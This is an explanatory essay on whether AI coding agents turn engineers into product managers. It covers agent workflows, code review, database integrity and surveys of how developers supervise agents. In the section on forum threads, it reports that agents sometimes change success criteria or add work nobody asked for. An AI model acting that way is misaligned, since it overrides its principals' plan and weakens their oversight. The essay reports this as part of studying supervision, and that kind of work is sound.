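# Whether AI coding tools turn engineers into product managers, and what auditing generated code requires

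## What engineers, product managers and coding agents do

Software engineers now often describe what they want in ordinary language and let an AI model write the code. Some people in the industry conclude that engineering is turning into product management, the job of deciding what software should do and for whom. Others reply that generated code can contain errors that nobody notices while using the program, so running it unchecked is unsafe regardless of the job title of the person who requested it.

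### The usual division of labour

A product manager decides what to build, relies on engineers to build it correctly, and accepts the result based on how it behaves when they open the page and press the button, and on whether customers get what they needed. The engineers choose the implementation, including which records to store, which other systems to call, and what happens when two people press the button at the same time. If the program loses an order in a situation the product manager never tried, the engineers are responsible.

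Large organisations divide this work among more roles, which follow one another in sequence. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development lifecycle from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists product managers who write requirements, architects who turn them into designs, engineers who build the designs, quality-assurance teams who verify the result, release teams who ship it and operations staff who monitor it.

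The title "product manager" also covers several different jobs, which confuses the dispute. *AI and the Future of the Product Role* (Cagan, 2026) describes "feature team" product managers, who coordinate the people needed to ship features that someone else has chosen, and "product owners", who manage the engineers' queue of work. Cagan expects companies to need fewer coordinators and thinks they are already phasing out the product owner. "Empowered" product managers are given a problem and have to find out what is worth building. They test prototypes on customers for value and usability, on stakeholders for viability, and on engineers for feasibility. If engineers are becoming product managers of any kind, it is presumably this one, though even these product managers rely on engineers to tell them whether an idea will work.

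Engineers never spent all their effort on typing. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) makes this point using older accounts of the field, including Peter Naur's argument that a project's lasting asset is its programmers' shared understanding, more than the text of the program. Automating the writing of code therefore does not by itself automate engineering, but agents now do much more than write code.

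### What a coding agent is

A coding agent works on a whole task, whereas a code-completion tool suggests the next line or block while a person types. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a language model with access to tools, running in a loop in which the model chooses an action, software executes it and returns the result, and the process repeats until the model judges the task complete. The tools are mostly the ones engineers use, such as compilers, debuggers, test frameworks and version control (which keeps every past version of the code).

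GitHub, which hosts code for a large part of the industry, offers a coding agent that works in its own temporary computing environment. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can explore a repository (a project's store of files), draw up a plan, edit the code, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main codebase. Each task is limited to one repository, one pull request and 59 minutes. These limits are specific to this product and are a poor guide to what the underlying models can do.

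By late 2026 agents write most of the code at some companies. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that they write about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Daily changes to the company's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. There is more disagreement about how well agents do the rest of the job. *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) rates them very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing, debugging, deploying and monitoring it, and predicts that they will improve. Anthropic's team already gives agents much of the reviewing and testing. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, the team's account is better evidence that agents are allowed to do this work than that they do it well.

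### One feature from request to production

Anthropic's playbook uses the example of a fictional insurer whose customers keep phoning to ask where their claims stand. Handlers spend roughly a third of their call time on these questions. J. Ortiz, who works in claims operations, wants the customer website to show each claim's status, next step and expected date.

Ortiz is the requester, the person who asks for the code and judges it by its visible behaviour, whatever their job title. Ortiz explains the problem to Claude, which asks about scope, users and constraints, as an analyst would, and drafts a short request. Ortiz corrects the draft, and the product manager ("product owner" in the playbook) accepts or rejects it. The request rules out new personal data in the website session, keeps the existing login, and leaves open whether outside loss adjusters need access.

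The next step is the specification, which states what the code must do, precisely enough to check the code against it. The agent drafts this too, using the request and the company's written policies on security, compliance and branding, and flags any conflicts. The product manager reviews the draft. Anthropic says this stage takes no engineering skill, which may be true of writing down what customers should see. The hard part is specifying what the requester does not think to mention. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of the instruction "add error handling to this function". Unless the requester specifies how, a model might catch exceptions, validate the input, return error codes or add a log, and it might choose differently the next time.

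An engineer then gives the specification to the agent in a read-only mode, and the agent proposes a plan that lists which files to change and in what order, the risks, and the tests that will verify the result. The insurer's plan records that the old claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new panel must cache, meaning that it keeps a recent copy of the answer instead of asking again each time. Ortiz's request doesn't mention this limit, and nobody would hit it in a demonstration, because one person clicking sends far fewer requests. Once the engineer accepts the plan, the agent writes the code, often in a single pass.

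The agent also writes and runs the tests, which are small programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Here the tests cover the four states a claim can be in, and a screenshot has to match the approved design.

When the agent opens the pull request, a server reruns the tests automatically and other agents review the change. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* shows what such a review might report for the insurer's panel:

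- The panel asks the claims system for data every time the page redraws, although the plan said it must cache.
- When a request fails, the program writes the whole response into a log, policyholder's name included.
- No test covers a paid claim that has no expected date.

The example is Anthropic's own illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often agents catch such faults, but it does show what kind of faults there are to catch. The panel could have the caching and logging faults and still look right on Ortiz's screen. The reviewing agent finds the caching fault only because it reads the plan as well as the changed lines.

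People have kept control of merging changes into the main codebase for longer than any other step. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools. With three of them (Cursor, Devin and Copilot), an agent made the first recorded change in at least 96 percent of cases, but agents authorised fewer than 0.1 percent of the merges. The person who authorised a merge may not have read the code, however. Among pull requests made with OpenAI's tools, by far the largest group, 76.5 percent went straight from initial development to being merged or closed, with no recorded review. Someone may have read them without it being logged.

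Ninety-four percent of that data comes from the middle of 2025, and the rules have loosened since. GitHub announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count towards the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. Anthropic tells its customers to require a human "code owner" for every part of the codebase because GitHub can count a bot's approval. Its own Claude Code team is less strict. According to Wang, a classifier sorts each change by risk to determine whether it needs two human reviewers, one or none, though some parts of the code always need at least one.

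After the merge, the code goes into production, where customers use it. The Claude Code team puts a new feature behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a change to the code. Employees get the feature first and the public later. The feature's author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble, and can turn the flag off or undo the change. In Anthropic's fuller scheme, agents also monitor the live system and write up any fault as a new request. Quick reversal works well for a broken panel but less well for code that writes to a database, because switching off the code does not repair the records it has already damaged.

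### A table of customers

Suppose the insurer keeps its customers in this database table:

| id | email | name | credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana@example.com | Ana | $40 |
| 2 | ben@example.com | Ben | $10 |

A *row* is one record in the table, such as the line about Ana. A *key* is a column, or a set of columns, whose value identifies a single row. For example, id 2 identifies Ben's row. A *unique constraint* is a rule, enforced by the database, that no two rows may share the same value in given columns. With this rule on the email column, the database rejects a second row for ana@example.com, no matter how the program trying to add it was written.

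An *upsert* updates a record if it exists and inserts it if it does not. An upsert for ben@example.com with the name "Benjamin" changes row 2, while one for cleo@example.com adds row 3. A *transaction* is a group of writes that take effect together or not at all. Moving $20 of credit from Ana to Ben takes two writes. If the system crashes between them, a transaction leaves both balances as they were.

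A *race condition* is an error that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular order. For example, if Cleo double-clicks the sign-up button, the website can send two requests at once. If both requests check the table for Cleo before either has added a row, both find nothing and both insert one. Someone who tests the form with a single click won't see this error. A unique constraint on the email column would prevent the second insert.

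An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting Ana's credit to $60 is idempotent, but adding $20 is not, so a program that retries after losing its network connection may well add the money twice. An *invariant* is a condition that must always hold in the data, such as one account per email address. The table above satisfies that invariant, but a table with no unique constraint would too, until someone double-clicked and created a duplicate account. Until then, the rows look identical, which is part of why a faulty upsert can go unnoticed.

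### Time, skill and responsibility

The claim that engineers are becoming product managers can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim that AI coding tools turn engineers into product managers can be about how engineers spend their time, which can be measured and differs between teams. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that writing code and tests rarely slows the Claude Code team down any more, and that verification, review and security have become the bottleneck.

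The claim can also be about what skill the work needs, and how engineers spend their time is weak evidence for that. An engineer could write nothing but English all day and still be the only person who knows that the panel has to cache. Alenezi names three tasks that remain once routine coding is automatic: deciding what to build, judging whether the output is correct, and settling who is answerable for it. Product managers have always decided what to build, but they relied on engineers to judge correctness. That judgment requires an audit, which establishes that code meets its specification by reading it, testing it and checking what the database enforces. The skill claim therefore depends on whether anyone still has to do that audit, and whether a person who cannot read code could do it.

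Employers, contracts and laws decide who answers for errors. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including code an AI wrote, and that this means understanding what it does. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, which is approving a particular change, from accountability for the code once it is in use. A team can remain accountable for a change that an automatic rule merged without a person's approval. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper proposing that agents take over most approvals, keeps human sign-off for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

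A company can easily make people responsible for work they lack the skill to judge. For example, it can require a product manager to approve a database change they can't evaluate. The company then has someone to hold accountable if customers' records are lost, but the approval doesn't make that loss any less likely.

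## The argument that prompting is product management

The argument that engineers are becoming product managers starts from a change in costs. It has four steps:

1. Coding agents have made it cheap to turn a description of a program into code.
2. The scarce input is now deciding what to build and describing it well.
3. Deciding what to build, and describing it, is a product manager's work.
4. So an engineer who spends the day prompting, which means giving a model instructions in ordinary language, is doing product management.

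Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls the second step the Product Management Bottleneck. *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* compares coding agents to the typewriter, which made writing easier and left writers stuck on what to write. Software teams now have the same trouble. Ng defines product management as "the art and science of deciding what to build", so half of the third step is true by definition.

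The other half, describing, is less well supported. Ng's own example of product work has little to do with writing descriptions. Ng's team couldn't agree which of four features users would prefer, so it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the answers contradicted Ng's guess. Ng advises using the survey to correct one's picture of the users and then deciding from that picture, rather than simply building the winner, because the picture will help with later decisions too. An engineer who pastes someone else's ticket into a coding agent does none of this and is closer to Cagan's "product owner".

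The second step also overlooks that when coding speeds up, everything that hasn't sped up becomes a bottleneck, not just deciding what to build. Ng mentions a legal department that needs a week to review what a team built in a day, but that doesn't imply that engineers will take over legal work. Anthropic's Claude Code team says that its bottleneck is verification, review and security. Checking code is engineering work, so faster coding could just as well make engineers do more engineering.

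### Who makes the argument

Ng argues for generalists in *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, a letter published in April 2026 in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Ng writes that some teams have cut the number of engineers per product manager from about eight to as few as one so that decisions keep pace with the code, but that communication between the two then slows the work. The fastest teams Ng sees have engineers who understand users well enough to decide what to build, and build it, without asking. Ng wants engineers to learn product skills and product managers to learn to build. DeepLearning.AI's business is teaching new skills, so it benefits when people take this sort of advice.

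Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to executives, predicts that 60 percent of organisations will adopt smaller engineering teams at scale by 2029, up from 15 percent in 2026. These "tiny teams" typically have four or five members, including a product manager, a designer and at least one engineer who works mainly through AI, and each member takes on parts of the others' jobs. Aliyah Camacho, a Gartner analyst, told the trade publication CIO Dive that software engineers are becoming "product engineers". Product managers can then leave the details of each feature to the engineers and concentrate on the product's vision. Even with smaller teams, Gartner expects companies to need more engineers.

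The software author Gojko Adzic predicts that everyone will be a product manager in five years, meaning that other people will take over most of what product managers now do. Experts in a business will build their own products with agents, and teams will shrink until a company can't justify a dedicated product manager for each. Adzic expects people without product skills to build things no customer asked for, and many of those products to fail. Adzic also assumes, without arguing for it, that the code will be flawless, which leaves out the whole dispute about faulty code.

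Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic and has an obvious interest in its success, made the prediction with the shortest deadline. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that by the end of 2026 "everyone is going to be a product manager, and everyone codes". He also expected "builder" to start replacing engineers' job title. With a few weeks of 2026 left, companies are still hiring engineers. In September, *We are all Product Engineers now* cited figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that engineering's share of hiring had risen from 46 to 55 percent, although entry-level hiring had fallen steeply.

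In *The Developer's Manifesto for the Age of LLMs*, O'Toole describes giving similar advice to a team of engineers at Google. When one of them asked what to do, O'Toole answered, "We need to become Product Managers." O'Toole explains that this means defining what the software should do, setting direction and validating results, and tells developers to think like architects. A product manager in the usual sense does not validate code or design its architecture, so O'Toole seems to be using the title for a senior engineer who writes less code by hand.

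### Product managers who commit code

Product managers are also taking on engineering work. Maxime Prades, who leads product at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, told Atlassian that every product manager there can now contribute to the codebase or fix a bug straight from a chat thread. So can the product marketers and user operations staff. One product manager built a separate repository of imitation Cursor screens so colleagues can mock up a realistic new feature in minutes. Atlassian and Cursor both sell tools for this way of working, and they had just launched a joint product. Mistakes by someone who can't judge code matter less in a separate repository of prototypes, because no customer's data depends on it. Bug fixes to the real product are riskier, and Atlassian's account doesn't cover how they are checked.

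In *The Rise of Product Engineers*, Renaldi reports the same mixing of roles among client teams. Designers show users working prototypes, and engineers build a feature end to end before handing it to designers to refine. Renaldi was promoting a course on AI for product leaders, but still admits that many of the prototypes are far from ready for production.

If product decisions were the bottleneck, one might expect companies to hire more product managers per engineer. Some have a fairly high proportion. Atlassian's *The bottleneck keeps shifting* reports that Gamma, a maker of presentation software with just over 70 staff, has one product manager for every four engineers. But in *The AI Product Operating Model*, Gupta and Varma (2026) report that Cursor has one product manager for 40 engineers and that OpenAI's coding product Codex started with two for about 40. They also write that Anthropic's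 engineers ship features without consulting a product manager.

These numbers are consistent with Ng's argument. A company with one product manager for 40 engineers presumably has engineers making product decisions, as Ng recommends, and Prades says the product side is often the bottleneck at Cursor. But if both a rising and a falling ratio fit the theory, the ratio is poor evidence for it. These companies also make tools for people much like their own staff. An engineer at Cursor can guess what a programmer wants from a code editor more easily than an engineer at an insurer can guess what a claims handler wants.

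### Whose judgement is scarce

Product management is an activity as well as a job, and engineers and designers can do it, just as product managers can write code. Some people who build with agents conclude that companies need product managers more than ever because good judgement is now the limiting factor, but this assumes that the judgement has to come from product managers. Even if the activity becomes more valuable, the job might not, because a company may prefer one person who can both decide what to build and build it to two people who have to pass tickets to each other.

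Engineering needs judgement of its own, as one personal project shows. In *Claude wrote me a 400 commit RSS reader app*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, an engineer describes having Claude build a service for saving articles to read later. The engineer "mostly felt like a product manager" and, after the first day, merged most changes without looking at them. Few of those changes needed fixing or undoing, and a bug report typed as a prompt fixed most of the ones that did.

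This is about the strongest support one person's experience can give the argument, and it dates from Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model. But the same engineer had planned much of the high-level design and the data model (the layout of the records a program keeps). A feature that read articles aloud stayed buggy until it had a sturdier design. Claude also wrote its own fragile text-matching rules instead of using standard tools for reading web pages, which the engineer noticed partly because of experience.

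The comments on the post are largely about this kind of judgement. One commenter thought Claude's main weakness was taste, because it would fix on a bad idea instead of stepping back to look for a better one. The engineer replied that Claude was superhuman at coding once it knew what to do, but sometimes took an approach that an expert wouldn't. Another commenter pointed out that people with no background in computers wouldn't know what to ask for, because they lack even a rough picture of a database behind a website. All of this is engineering judgement rather than knowledge of customers, and the engineer was supplying it while feeling like a product manager.

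### What a manager can leave unread

Engineers who describe themselves as managers of agents make a related argument. In *We Are All Managers Now*, Cairns recalls that moving from lead engineer to engineering manager cut development from almost all of the job to about 10 percent. Success then meant the team's success, whether or not Cairns had written any code. Cairns thinks every engineer who works mainly through AI now has to make the same change and guide a "team" of agents.

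Managers do leave a lot of code unread, and product managers read almost none. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) explains why this usually works. If another team handed over a service that resizes images, Willison, a programmer with 25 years of experience, would read the instructions and start using it, and would open the code only if something went wrong. Willison had come to treat Claude Code the same way, and no longer reviewed every line even of production code. This felt uncomfortable because a team of people is accountable for its work and has a reputation to lose, while Claude Code "does not have a professional reputation".

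The analogy with managing people therefore depends on the unstated premise that someone who understands the code has checked it and will answer for it. A product manager at the insurer can reasonably accept a feature without reading the code because the engineers have done this. If a model replaces the engineers, the product manager still accepts the code, but it may not have been looked at by anyone who understands it. The check is gone unless something else supplies it, such as another engineer, a set of tests, a reviewing agent or a rule in the database.

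One could answer that a model can earn trust through its record. Willison half accepts this, since Claude Code keeps getting straightforward tasks right. Anthropic, unlike its model, also has a commercial reputation to protect. I think these are reasons for some trust, but a record covers only the errors that somebody noticed. Even after a hundred features have worked in a demonstration, we know little about what happens when two customers press the button at once. Willison also worries about "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing bad has happened yet.

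Employers still hold the human responsible. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer whose features, generated with Claude Code, crashed the company's product twice. The engineer's boss threatened to fire the engineer if it happened again.

Good engineers also question the request. The blogger ezyang (2026) imagines a very senior engineer who has just joined a big technology company to lead a multi-year project. The engineer would spend the first weeks reading code and documents, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. A coding agent might ask a few questions and then start work, and most users would find it odd if it asked about neighbouring teams' priorities. A product manager who delegates to experienced engineers therefore has some protection against a badly thought-out request. A better prompt can ask the agent to raise objections, but its writer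 has to realise that there may be something to object to.

### One sentence about passwords

Suppose Ortiz, the claims-operations employee at the fictional insurer, types: "Let customers who forget their password reset it by email." The usual design is for the program to email a link containing a secret code. Anyone who opens the link can choose a new password, so for as long as the link works, it is as good as a password itself. Ortiz's sentence leaves at least these questions open:

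| Open question | What a poor choice does | Would Ortiz notice in a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| What about customers who never gave an email address? | They stay locked out and phone the call centre | Only by thinking to ask |
| What does the page show if no account has that address? | "No such customer" lets a stranger find out who holds a policy | Yes, but the message looks helpful |
| How long does the link work? | A link in an old mailbox still opens the account a year later | No |
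| How does the program produce the secret code? | If it uses the time of day, an attacker can guess it | No |
| Does a reset log out every other device? | A thief who is already logged in stays logged in | Only by testing with two devices |

A product manager would decide how to handle customers without an email address and leave the method of generating the secret code to an engineer, since customers have no preference about random number generators. The remaining decisions involve both roles. For example, how long the link works is a tradeoff between convenience and safety. Ortiz can make that tradeoff once someone explains that it exists, which an engineer would normally have done, probably in a two-minute conversation.

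The decisions also affect one another. Say Ortiz does think about safety and asks for a link that works only once. Some companies run security software that opens every link in incoming mail to look for viruses. That software may use up the link before the customer clicks it, so the customer sees an error and asks for another link, which fails in the same way. A common fix is to have the link open a page with a button and count the link as used only when somebody presses the button. Ortiz's request was sensible, but following it literally would have produced a feature that worked on Ortiz's own screen and failed for some customers.

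A good model will probably handle most of this without help, because password resets are common and the standard precautions appear in much public code. I worry more about facts peculiar to the insurer. Perhaps a married couple hold separate policies under one email address, because the old system let accounts share an address. The program then has to determine which spouse's password to reset. If it picks the first matching row, one spouse could repeatedly request a reset and change the other's password. The model can account for this only if it checks the data or somebody mentions the shared addresses, and Ortiz may not know that they matter.

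### What each conclusion needs

This argument has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, engineers now spend more of their time deciding what to build and describing it. In the strong version, building software no longer takes engineering knowledge, so anyone who can describe what they want can do an engineer's job.

The weak conclusion requires only that producing code has become easy, while deciding what to build and describing it have not. It doesn't depend on whether the code is any good, and it matters little whether the deciding and describing are called product management. Surveys and observation are needed to establish how much engineers' days have changed.

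Even if all four steps are true, the strong conclusion doesn't follow without two more premises. The first is that something other than an engineer reliably establishes that the code is correct, including in situations the requester never tried. The second is that the requester can describe everything that matters, or that the model will fill the gaps as a good engineer would. The password request depends mostly on the second premise.

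In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss assumes that agents will take over the rest of the development process as well as writing the code, and tells readers who disagree to stop reading there. On that assumption, the work "possibly safe" from automation is deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good and making the result a pleasure to use. Voss, whom Bronsdon (2026) identifies in *AI Codes* as head of developer relations at Arize, works in AI evaluation and so has a professional interest in the second of these. It is also the one that fits least well under product management, because deciding what counts as a good password reset, for example, includes knowing that attackers guess codes.

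Ng comes close to the strong conclusion in *Open Questions About the Future of Software Engineering*, a letter written ahead of DeepLearning.AI's April 2026 developer conference, arguing that even reading generated code is "not that important" because one can ask a model about it. Asking does help a lot. Ortiz could ask whether an attacker can guess the code in the link, and would probably get a correct answer, but knowing to ask this takes some engineering knowledge. Ng adds that how far engineers can or should move away from the code is changing quickly, and lists the key skills of a senior engineer among the open questions.

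Willison, by contrast, thinks a programmer's conversations with an agent would read as "moon language" to most people. If that's right, much of the describing in the second step is engineering done in English, and an engineer who stops writing code still uses what they learned from writing it.

### Designing the process that writes the code

Another reply is that engineers will write little code, but that this doesn't make them managers. Hilton (2026), in *From Stonemasons to Carpenters*, describes a grandfather who was a carpenter and built concrete bridges in California. Masons once built bridges by laying each stone, but the grandfather's crew spent most of its time building wooden forms, the moulds for the concrete. Hilton thinks engineers are making the same shift, from writing code to building the tests, documentation and guardrails that shape generated code.

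Hilton also writes that "Everyone is a Product Manager now", because the most important question has become what to build. But the carpenter in the story is not a product manager. Someone else decided where the bridge should go, and the carpenter had to know how wet concrete behaves.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) makes a similar case more formally, arguing that the central task of engineering shifts towards designing and controlling the processes in which people and machines create software together. People used to run tests at the end to check whether the code worked. Now agents also run them during development and use the results to revise the code. A company's written guidelines become instructions that limit what agents may do. The argument is conceptual, without measurements of working teams, but it describes a job that a product manager couldn't simply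 take over.

Before Ortiz prompts for the password reset, an engineer working this way might provide one approved function for producing secret codes and instruct agents to use no other. The engineer could also add a test that requests two links in a row and fails unless the first stops working, and a rule that sends any change that touches logins to a human reviewer. Ortiz and later requesters could then prompt much more safely. Gartner's tiny teams depend on similar support, since separate "platform engineering" teams supply them with standard workflows and self-service AI tools. Renaldi likewise says that designers can ship code close to production quality when the agent has the engineers' rules to work from.

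Cherny appears to agree that such supports are needed, despite February's prediction. In a remark that Willison (2026) quoted on 11 September, Cherny listed some of them, including automated refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Without them, Cherny said, a team can end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain down the line".

If this reply is right, engineers still need engineering knowledge, and may need more of it, because they have to foresee faults in code that nobody has written yet. But one good set of guardrails can serve many requesters, so a company might need only a small number of excellent engineers, although Gartner expects otherwise.

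The carpentry comparison also has a weakness that Hilton doesn't discuss. Hilton expects engineers to spend more of their time on a program's external behaviour, as carpenters spend theirs on the outside of the bridge. But a form fixes only the outer shape of the concrete, and if the crew pours badly, there can be a hollow behind the smooth surface.

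## What engineers do with the time they no longer spend writing code

Engineers who save time with AI could spend it talking to customers and planning features, as the argument about product management predicts. They could also spend it checking the model's work, starting more tasks or going home earlier. Researchers have studied this by sending questionnaires, watching engineers work and analysing the activity logs of software projects.

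### Less writing and slightly more reviewing

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same engineers twice, which few other researchers have done. The October 2024 questionnaire had 158 eligible respondents and the April 2025 questionnaire had 101, with 95 people completing both. All were professional software engineers who already used AI coding assistants, most often GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Forty-one percent of the October respondents lived in New Zealand, where the researchers work.

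Respondents rated whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when using an assistant, from 1 ("much less") through 3 ("about the same") to 5 ("much more"). These are the average ratings from the 88 people in the comparison over time:

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring code | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
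| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

In April, 82 percent of all respondents reported spending less time writing code, and 2 percent reported spending more. Reviewing was the only task that scored above the midpoint, and only slightly. None of the six changes between October and April is statistically significant by itself.

Vella and Blincoe also compared creation (designing, writing and refactoring) with verification (reviewing, testing and debugging). The gap between the two averages grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Verification averaged 2.92 in April, just under "about the same", so these engineers were spending slightly less time on it than they would without AI. They had cut their time on creation by more.

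### Directing, evaluating and correcting

Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported spending less time on the six tasks overall, so where did the time go? Vella and Blincoe propose that much of it went into a category they call supervisory engineering work, which has three parts:

- *Directing* means telling the assistant what to do, giving it context, and trying again when the output misses the mark.
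- *Evaluating* means reading the output and deciding what to accept, change or reject.
- *Correcting* means fixing errors and fitting the output into the existing code.

An engineer who rejects a suggestion halfway through writing a function has evaluated code, but probably wouldn't call that "reviewing", which usually means reading a colleague's finished change. Directing the tool happens before there is any output to review. The six ratings could therefore miss a lot of the time engineers spend evaluating and directing.

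One respondent's example suggests that directing an assistant is different from a product manager's job. The respondent was using React, a popular library for building web pages, and asked the assistant to track the width of a component on the page. This didn't work until the respondent named the React feature to use and said when to take the measurement. Some respondents described their new work as "design" or "higher-level thinking", but when they went into detail, they mostly described steering the assistant and deciding which of its suggestions to keep.

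The supervisory category comes from respondents' written comments. No question covered how many hours supervision takes, and Vella and Blincoe present the category as an interpretation for others to test. Some ratings of "much less" might also mean that each function takes half as long to write, even if the respondent now writes twice as many.

The six tasks don't include talking to users or choosing features, so an engineer who had become a part-time product manager could have said so only in the comments. Vella and Blincoe found four themes in the comments about workflow, none of them about deciding what to build: less routine coding, asking AI instead of searching the web, supervising generated code, and deciding how far to trust it.

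### More productive but less absorbed

In both questionnaires, 84 percent of respondents said that AI had improved their productivity. Between the two, the average rating for flow, the ability to concentrate without interruption, fell from 3.54 to 3.36, and the rating for cognitive load, or mental effort, fell from 3.74 to 3.60 (higher is better for both). Both falls are small enough to be chance. Both averages also stayed above the midpoint, so respondents still thought on balance that AI helped. But the share who said AI had made at least one aspect of their experience worse rose from 14 to 27 percent.

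Vella and Blincoe call this combination the productivity-experience paradox. One respondent spent less time "in the zone" because waiting for generated code made them switch tasks more often. Respondents did get faster feedback on their work, the only one of the three aspects of experience to change significantly. The share whose main concern was whether anyone could maintain the code later rose from 3 percent in October to 19 percent in April.

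These are all self-reports, and engineers can misjudge how AI affects their work. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The survey also leaves out people who tried AI tools and gave up on them, and it predates today's agents, which can finish whole tasks while the engineer does something else.

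### What activity logs showed in the Copilot years

Activity logs don't rely on self-report, and one early result from them contradicts the product-management argument. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann et al., 2025), which Vella and Blincoe cite, found that developers with access to GitHub Copilot put more of their effort into coding and less into project management. The shift was largest among less experienced developers.

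This result is now mostly of historical interest. Copilot was then mainly a code-completion tool, so developers still had to write the program but could write more of it per hour. An agent that takes over the whole task changes the incentive to spend time coding. Project management also differs from product management. It means tracking who is doing what and whether it is finished, so developers could do less of it without making fewer decisions about what to build.

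Xu and colleagues (2026), also cited by Vella and Blincoe, analyzed logs from open-source projects before and after Copilot arrived and found a different pattern among senior engineers. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less original code. The two analyses may be compatible, because less experienced developers accounted for most of the overall rise in output, and senior developers would have to review the additional code.

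### One task through seven stages

Research on supervising machines is much older than coding agents. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank used the term "supervisory control" for the work of a person who directs and monitors a remotely operated undersea vehicle that acts on its own between interventions. Sheridan later divided this work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) revises those stages for coding agents, based on observations of 19 experienced developers. Each developer brought a task from a real project, worked on it with their usual agents for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers used the diagrams and recordings to identify seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

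Suppose an engineer at the fictional insurer has to make the website email customers whenever their claim moves to a new status.

The engineer starts with the *plan*. One participant in the study writes down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions. In this example, the situation might be that a claim has four possible statuses, the success criterion that each change of status produces one email, and the caution that the agent must not modify the old claims system. The engineer asks the agent to criticise the plan, and it points out that some customers have no email address. The engineer asks Ortiz in claims operations, who wants those customers to get a letter, and revises the plan. Developers often repeat these steps several times before handing over the work. Sheridan's supervisor had to translate the plan into commands for the machine in a separate stage, but a coding agent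 can work from the plan directly.

While the agent works, the engineer alternates between monitoring it and waiting. Monitoring means reading the agent's reasoning and watching which files it changes. The engineer can correct a misunderstood detail without stopping the agent, but if it starts rewriting the claims system, the engineer stops it and goes back to the plan. Waiting can mean watching YouTube, as one participant admitted, or planning another task for another agent.

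When the agent finishes, the engineer starts the *review*, which includes running the tests, reading the changed code and trying the feature. The emails arrive as expected. But when the engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a test claim, the customer gets another email. The program sends one whenever anyone saves the claim, even if its status hasn't changed.

The engineer now *teaches* the agent by explaining the error and telling it to compare the old status with the new one. While the agent works, the engineer monitors or waits again, then reviews the new version. The email's subject line is also clumsy, so the engineer rewords it by hand, which is quicker than writing another prompt. After this *manual fix*, the engineer goes straight back to reviewing.

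Once everything works, the engineer may choose to *update assets*, the lasting files and documents that guide agents in later tasks. For example, the engineer could add a note that the claims system saves a claim after every small edit, so that the next agent to work on claims has it from the start.

The study has some limits as evidence about how engineers spend their time. The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. Participants also had to bring a task with a clearly defined goal, so somebody had made many product decisions before the session began. One of the 19 participants was a product manager, who used Claude Code to turn a scheduling program into a contact manager. The seven stages are meant to cover that session too, but Park and colleagues didn't measure how well anyone supervised, so we can't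 tell whether the product manager caught as many errors as the engineers.

### How developers move the effort around

Park and colleagues next applied the seven stages to three Reddit forums for developers. They collected 41,757 posts from mid-May to mid-August 2026, used a language model to find those with the most discussion of supervision, and analysed 102 threads containing 12,912 comments. The threads added evidence from longer projects and showed how work in one stage can reduce or increase work in another.

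Some demands came up in several stages. Developers had to keep agents to the plan, because agents would change the success criteria or add work nobody had asked for. They had to improve code that worked but was repetitive or hard to maintain. They also had to keep understanding a program they hadn't written. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function or migration (a change to a database's structure) without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

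Many developers put more effort into planning. They listed what the agent must not do as well as what it should do, or named the only files it could change. One had the agent ask questions about a feature until it had no more to ask. Some reported that a good enough plan let agents work for days without interruption, but nobody checked those reports.

Developers also had other agents do some of the supervision. In one arrangement, an "advisor" agent criticises the work of an "implementer" agent until it finds no more problems. Other developers turned advice they kept repeating into something permanent, such as a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One hook runs the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent detects a mistake before building on it.

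The researchers marked 1,114 passages about supervision in the first 30 threads they studied. About a third were about review, 21 percent about updating assets, 18 percent about planning, and only 4 percent about manual fixes. These figures show roughly what developers discuss, and people may write most about whatever gives them trouble. Most of the 102 threads came from a forum for Claude Code users, who may supervise differently from, say, engineers at a bank.

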